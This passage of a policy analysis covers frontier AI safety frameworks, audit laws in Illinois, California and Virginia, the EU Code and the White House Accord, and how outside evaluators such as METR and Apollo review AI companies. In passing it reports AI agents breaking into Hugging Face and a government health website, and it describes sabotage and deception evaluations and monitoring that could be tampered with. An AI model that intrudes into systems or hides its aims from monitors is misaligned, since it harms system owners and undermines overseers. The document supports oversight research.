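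Frameworks also spread through templates. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample document for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on what existing company policies had in common. METR says the sample doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. A developer in a hurry could still adopt the wording, and with it the choices that earlier companies made for their own models.

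### What outsiders changed in the drafting

The EU consulted most widely. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment on successive drafts. Meta refused to sign the final Code, saying it went far beyond the AI Act.

The Code did restore part of a risk category that a company had dropped. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework explains that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that the company would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and other work. Fortune (2025) reported that this turned a mandatory test into a voluntary consideration. Three months later, the final Code listed harmful manipulation among the four risks that every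 signatory must assess, and OpenAI's compliance document now covers it. Earlier drafts of the Code already included manipulation, so the drafters weren't reacting to OpenAI.

In the United States, much of the argument was about audits. California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A version of SB 53 would have introduced audits in 2030, but lawmakers removed that provision shortly before the final vote. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban before the law took effect.

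Illinois brought the audit back. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft filed on 11 May, reproduced much of the audit clause from the vetoed California bill, including the detailed assessment of internal controls and the signature of the lead auditor. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, the Senate passed the bill ten days later, after four floor amendments. The audit clause changed a good deal between that draft and the final Act:

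| Subject | Draft of 11 May | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety |
| Independence | No specific rule | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result |
| What the auditor sees | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, though the company can restrict copying and note-taking |
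| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance identified | Material deviations, with an explanation of each |
| Publication | Redacted report, with no deadline | Redacted report and a summary, within 30 days |
| What the state can see | Everything except what federal law requires the company to withhold | A copy from which the company can also remove trade secrets and other sensitive information |
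| Federal rules that can replace the state's | Must match its incident reporting | Must also require equivalent audits |

The final Act does more than the May draft to keep the auditor independent, but it gives the state less information. The draft would have let the Attorney General, who would decide whether to sue the company, read almost the entire report. The final Act lets the company withhold trade secrets from the Attorney General, although it must describe what it removed and why.

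It is hard to say who obtained these changes. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group the Transparency Coalition, says that the group's members offered input on the Illinois wording but doesn't say which clauses they influenced. A comparison of the texts shows that legislators added conflict-of-interest rules and allowed more redactions, perhaps at the urging of different parties.

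### What the Illinois auditor judges

The auditor examines the developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The auditor can also recommend improvements, but the Act mentions only improvements to the developer's processes for ensuring compliance.

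Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 80 percent on a test of weapons-related biology. A new model scores 75 percent, so the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test, applied the threshold and recorded their decision. If she thinks the threshold should have been 60 percent, the Act neither requires nor forbids her to say so. Her assessment of internal controls would be the natural place for that criticism, but her client wouldn't have asked for it.

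The audit also happens once a year, regardless of when products launch, so a company could release a model in February 2028 and not publish the first audit report covering it until 2029.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Because the fee can't depend on the result, the auditor has no immediate financial reason to approve. Upfront payment for credit ratings was meant to have the same effect. But the company can hire a different auditor the following year, and the Act has no rule for what happens if it dismisses an auditor before receiving the report. Illinois has adopted a weaker form of Gujarat's flat fee, but not its random assignment of auditors, central payment or rechecks.

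A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but it could help the Attorney General sue, because a company that fails to follow its own framework violates the bill. The version that passed the Senate, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. If following the framework meant a delay that cost the company $50 million, the fine would not deter a violation even if the company were certain to be caught, though the publicity might. Only the Attorney General can sue under the bill, and it gives nobody the power to block a release on safety grounds.

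The bill bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as addresses, owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Because the fines apply to a company's own promises, they also give it a reason to promise less. A company that skips a month of testing has broken the law if it committed to monthly tests, but probably hasn't if it committed to testing "as appropriate."

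OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal documents from their main safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's law and its public summary for the EU Code, and OpenAI describes it as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements". OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025. A separate legal document is a sensible way to deal with several overlapping laws. However, an auditor might check that less ambitious document instead of the main policy, and the company could drop a practice found only in the main policy without breaking its legal framework.

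### What reviewers do under the EU Code

The EU Code requires each signatory to assess, at least once a year, whether its own framework is still appropriate for the risks and whether the company has followed it. The EU's AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model, so officials can form their own view.

Outside evaluators have the narrower job of testing the model, and the signatory chooses and pays them. The signatory can go without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a suitable assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a company that prefers not to be tested has little reason to search hard. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

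A bad result can have much more serious consequences in the EU than in Illinois. The signatory has promised not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable, although it decides what counts as acceptable. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

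The Code also went through an adequacy review. Before companies could rely on it, the Commission and the member states' AI Board had to assess whether it covered the Act's requirements. They approved it in August 2025. None of the three American state laws requires a comparable review of a company's framework.

### California and Virginia prepare for auditors

Illinois has required audits but set only a general requirement that auditors be competent. California has started with rules for the auditors themselves. According to the Transparency Coalition's summary of two 2026 laws, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for private independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

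A register makes it possible to exclude dishonest auditors, but whether it also keeps out incompetent ones depends on what California requires for registration. The working groups could have more influence on the content of audits, because their standards may become what Illinois means by "best practices" for auditors. Consumer groups and researchers therefore have a chance to argue that auditors should also report whether a company's thresholds are strict enough, but they would need to do so soon, since Illinois audits begin in January 2028.

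Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of these organisations and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. Licensing could be stronger than registration because the state can set entry requirements and revoke licences, but the threat to revoke may not be credible when there are only a few private verifiers.

### The White House Accord and voluntary federal testing

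On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a description of four layers of oversight. A company first sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks the controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

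The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which does not address whether they are strict enough. A control meant to catch half of all hacking attempts would meet this standard if it caught half. Under the quoted clauses, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, and no one is required to publish it.

The Accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, a task that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could take over. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess companies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that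 leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the omissions she describes are real. Illinois does ban financial ties between assessors and the companies they assess.

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. If Congress did so, it could add criteria for auditors, which the voluntary steps lack. Otherwise, the law would have the same gap.

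An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a separate voluntary federal scheme for testing models before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting information systems. Outside pressure on the text came largely from industry. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a May draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, and that the final order cut this to 30 after objections from people including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the earlier version because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

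In August the White House went over the details of its AI framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026) says in a blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release and that the threshold is classified. Thirty days may be enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result. If the threshold is classified, outside researchers can't argue that it is too high, because they don't know what it is. There is a good reason for secrecy, though, since a published threshold for cyberattacks could show an adversary what the government is worried about.

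### Australia's plan for binding rules

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for frontier AI. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

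The sixth duty in Australia's plan is the most unusual, because it would have companies follow standards as they change. This could let a regulator raise the baseline if an outside review found it too low. Under the American state laws, the company decides how demanding its framework is and when to revise it.

There is also decent evidence that outsiders influenced the plan. A parliamentary committee had written to the prime minister on 12 October, and each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in its letter. The government said its plan aligned with those recommendations. But the government also published the findings of a review into an incident in which OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website, so it may already have been willing to act when the committee wrote.

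The plan has no draft legislation yet. The government still has to define what counts as a frontier AI company, decide what an independent evaluation involves and settle how evaluators would get access to confidential models.

| Instrument | Who sets the safety criteria | Who picks the reviewer | What becomes public | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | Anthropic | Anthropic | The policy | Anthropic |
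| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company | Each company, if it uses one | The framework | Each company |
| EU Code (2025) | The Code sets the process, each company its risk tiers | Each company | Summaries, where necessary | Each company, and the Commission under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Each company | Each company, if it uses one | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | Each company |
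| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Each company | Each company, if it uses one | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | Each company |
| Illinois' SB 315 (2026) | Each company | Each company | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Each company |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Working groups, for verifiers only | The client, from registered auditors | The register | These laws concern auditors, not releases |
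| Virginia's HB 797 (2026) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord (2026) | The companies, together and separately | Each company | No stated duty to publish audit reports | Each company |
| Federal testing (2026) | The government, with a classified threshold | The government does the testing, with partners | Little, because testing is confidential | Each company |
| Australia's plan (2026) | Parliament and a regulator | Undecided | The framework | Undecided |

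### When a rival releases without safeguards

Several frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones, and these exceptions have become broader over time. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe. The October 2024 version of its framework extended this to cases where any developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.

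OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

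The argument has some merit. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from one company's unprotected model, strict safeguards on an equally capable model may inconvenience legitimate users without stopping many attackers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the clause as a response to changes in the outside world and its conditions as a way to prevent abuse.

But every company can make the same calculation. Suppose a rival's release creates a 10 percent yearly chance of a disaster, and each other company that weakens its safeguards adds an independent 0.5 percent chance. If one company does so, the total rises from 10 to 10.45 percent, which it might reasonably call a small change. If five do, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.995⁵, or about 12.2 percent. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also allows a large drop. If a company blocks 99 percent of dangerous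 requests and its rival blocks 80 percent, the company could drop to 81 percent and still comply.

Fortune (2025) names the clause as one of the main targets of criticism when the framework came out. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework more broadly. It calls the new version clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without a specified level of confidence, outsiders can't see whether OpenAI has lowered its standard.

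The framework also allows the same result less conspicuously. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what competitors have released and how they protect it. The conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival appear only in the later clause, so the group could take a rival's weaker safeguards into account without formally announcing an adjustment.

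Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy put more weight on published roadmaps and risk reports.

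The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are close behind, because that is when pausing would hurt a company most. Under the new policy, the promise no longer applies in that situation. Anthropic could fairly answer that a company that intends to keep going in that situation should say so, and that outsiders are better off with an accurate policy than a reassuring one.

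The state laws do little to prevent such changes. A company that weakens the framework it uses for legal compliance has to publish the new version and a justification, but no outsider has to accept the justification. An Illinois auditor would then check compliance with the weaker version.

Companies can also become stricter without the law requiring it. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its framework and applied tougher safeguards during training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. This substantial change goes against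 the idea that competition always weakens safeguards. It also followed a serious incident, as did the changes to British cladding rules and 737 MAX certification.

### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

A law can also let a baseline fall by tying it to industry practice. California and Illinois require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If most companies stopped testing for a particular danger, a framework that omitted the test could become consistent with the consensus. Under the White House Accord, the largest developers will meet to agree on those practices.

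Legislators refer to best practice because they can't rewrite a statute each time testing methods improve. Such a reference stays current as the practice changes, and somebody has already shown the practice to be feasible.

The EU Code mostly requires more than best practice, which is what model developers accept among themselves. It requires model evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which its glossary places beyond best practice. An outside researcher who publishes a better test can therefore argue that companies ought to use it, even if none does yet. The state of the art could also fall short of what safety requires if the best available tests are poor.

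German law has a stricter alternative. In a 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three legal standards. "Generally accepted rules of technology" follow what most practitioners do and so lag behind new developments. The "state of technology" follows the most advanced methods. Under the "state of science and technology", which applied to reactors, the operator must take whatever precautions current science considers necessary. If nobody can yet provide them, the authorities can't license the plant. None of the American instruments is nearly this strict, and applying the standard to AI would be difficult while scientists disagree about which precautions are necessary.

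American courts can partly correct lax industry norms by holding companies liable even when they followed normal practice. In 1928, two barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. Their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tug companies supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the appeals court still held the tug owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

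The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that followed every industry norm. Illinois bill SB 315 creates no new right for injured people to sue, but it leaves their existing rights intact, so compliance would not necessarily protect a developer. The bill doesn't ask an auditor to judge whether the developer's thresholds are reasonable. A court could decide that they were not, but only after someone had been harmed.

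The Illinois General Assembly's final text would also let a developer meet federal standards instead of the state's own requirements, provided the state's emergency agency has designated the federal law, regulation or guidance document that contains them. A developer that chose this route and then failed to meet those standards would be breaking state law. Another Illinois bill has a similar clause that accepts a commitment to the EU's requirements.

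These arrangements save companies from writing several versions of the same document, but they spread any weakness in the chosen text to another jurisdiction. SB 315 guards against this by requiring the federal rules to be substantially equivalent and to include outside audits. The May draft would have had the agency designate those rules through formal rulemaking, which normally allows public comment. The Act instead has the agency designate them on its website, so outsiders who think the federal version is weaker may not be able to object before companies start to rely on it.

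## What outside evaluators have been able to do at AI companies

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so for now outside evaluators work at AI companies on whatever terms they can negotiate. Brundage and colleagues surveyed those terms as of December 2025. Most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, while a few had earlier or deeper access. Companies often changed their systems after an evaluation without inviting another. Some system cards, the documents companies publish about new models, mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

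### Testing before release

METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, are among the few evaluators that companies allow to test unreleased models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its pre-release risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. The tests compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

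These evaluators bring their own tests, but the company decides what they see and sometimes what they can publish. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning traces and answered a checklist of questions about the assessment's assumptions. Because METR had seen confidential information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could at least take it into account.

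Government testers have had deeper access than most outside evaluators. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI, the British institute, prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. A tester who can switch off one layer of protection can test whether the next layer works, which an ordinary user can't do.

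### Reviewing a company's own argument

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal critique by staff, sample test data and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR followed up with written questions and interviews, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

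METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its intentions during complex tasks, because it would have to write out its reasoning. METR thought the model might act on a bad goal "instinctively", without writing anything about it. A draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the problems in the draft, though the totals don't show exactly how many.

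Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions to the report. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable. Readers can't judge text they can't see, so it is useful that someone outside the company had seen what was removed.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy. Its next review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate.

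Yet METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. A reviewer's agreement with a company therefore needs careful reading, since someone who saw only METR's conclusion would think that Anthropic's case had held up.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during the process, and METR expected the company to revise its public report. METR so published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the anticipated revision, and recommended reading the first. Publishing both reviews lets a company correct its mistakes without removing the record of what the reviewer found.

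In these reviews, METR went beyond checking conformity and judged whether the evidence supported a claim about risk. It also argued that Anthropic had defined the danger too narrowly, because AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. But Anthropic had chosen which claims to make, and the models were already in use when the reviews came out. The company can also go without a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so.

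### Four levels of assurance

A review can be called independent whether the team spent three weeks typing prompts or a year reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a review deserves. The last column gives their view as of January 2026, and the cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
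| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, with filters on or off, and some internal information about it | Differences between policy and practice; anything concealed | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the systems' inner workings, test logs, safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
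| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Tampered monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computer use, plus surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

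At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They might correctly report that its main chatbot has good safeguards and never learn of a riskier version that only employees use. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. AAL-3 should catch most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which nobody trusts the company, such as when auditors check whether two rival countries are keeping an agreement.

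Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

They also propose stricter requirements for the auditor's independence at higher levels. AAL-1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. For AAL-2, auditors would need income from several sources, published terms of engagement, and a waiting period before staff moved between the auditor and the company. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, as in the Gujarat trial. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

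Published terms should discourage auditor shopping, because outsiders could see that a company had moved to an auditor who asked for less. But the proposal leaves the payment model open. An industry levy and a philanthropic grant would both satisfy the rule for AAL-3, even though they create different pressures.

Nine of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company or UL Solutions, all of which test or certify AI or could expect more work if companies adopted the plan. These affiliations are a reason to scrutinize the recommendation that every frontier developer buy an audit, but they cast less doubt on the account of what evaluators lack, which the later disputes largely support.

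### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and were then invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

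On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, whether a promised slowdown in development was real. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it couldn't remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly made a matching pledge of "employee-like access".

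Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks with its staff will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

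Some evidence from factory inspections supports this worry, since teams with a returning auditor reported slightly fewer violations. But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless if nobody explains them. It is hard to give evaluators that access without risking that they befriend the people they talk to.

A report that explained exactly how to get past a safeguard against biological weapons would be dangerous to publish in full, so Chiodo's view that reserving any right to redact meant Anthropic had "already lost the game" seems too strong. Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, and a company that can't delete a finding for being unfavourable can still call the evidence for it proprietary. One possible check is for evaluators to comment publicly on redactions,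 as METR did on Anthropic's in 2025, if they can disagree as openly as they can agree.

Anthropic started with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly because it is urgent, although the company thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about testing "elements" of the idea at the nonprofits' own expense.

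OpenAI published its own expectations for outside assessors later in September. Constantin (2026) counts four areas of work and seven principles in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. That delay protects users if the problem is a security flaw, but the public could end up reading about a repaired system without learning how bad the original was, unless the evaluator describes both, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

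### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

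Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied doing.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

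The Wall Street Journal had already reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes that report and adds that OpenAI said the misconduct went further. Part of the dispute may therefore be about the same conversations, which Korbak considered his job and OpenAI considered a breach. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was shared and whether anyone had authorised it.

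Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make outside reviews harder. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which documents matter, and employees who aren't sure what the rules allow have good reason to say nothing.

In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion with them. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, but in November it gave METR less access than METR wanted.

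### What the November agreements allow

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an AI company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ by evaluator. Transluce described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of Apollo's announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

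| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, from early December |
| Employees it can speak to | Those OpenAI has approved; for others, it must first involve OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
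| What OpenAI can ask it to remove | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if the system's logs show the gap, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also makes it easier for OpenAI to keep a finding out of the report when the finding is hard to document.

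The requirement to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee is more worrying, because someone who wanted to report a problem discreetly would have to let the company know first. After the October dismissals, clear rules might reassure approved staff that they can speak freely, but they don't help unapproved staff.

Transluce can request more access during its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it could act on a finding that the public never sees, as the board committees under the White House Accord are supposed to do.

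METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run, using the access OpenAI has agreed to. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators ideally have access, including to training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

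Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent review.

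Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mother Jones, one of the harshest critics, discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

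On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the pilots fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo's four months and its access to training data and monitoring records go beyond a typical AAL-1 review. But AAL-2 also covers how a company makes decisions, with interviews in departments such as policy and product, whereas the pilots concentrate on models and safeguards. Access to the internal messages that Von Arx wants evaluators to read comes only at AAL-3. Her criticism is fair given what Altman promised, but almost no one in the industry has had that kind of access.

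### Money and staff

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the leading AI companies have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people.

The growth is recent. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for long-term donors and said fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which builds industry-specific tests, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

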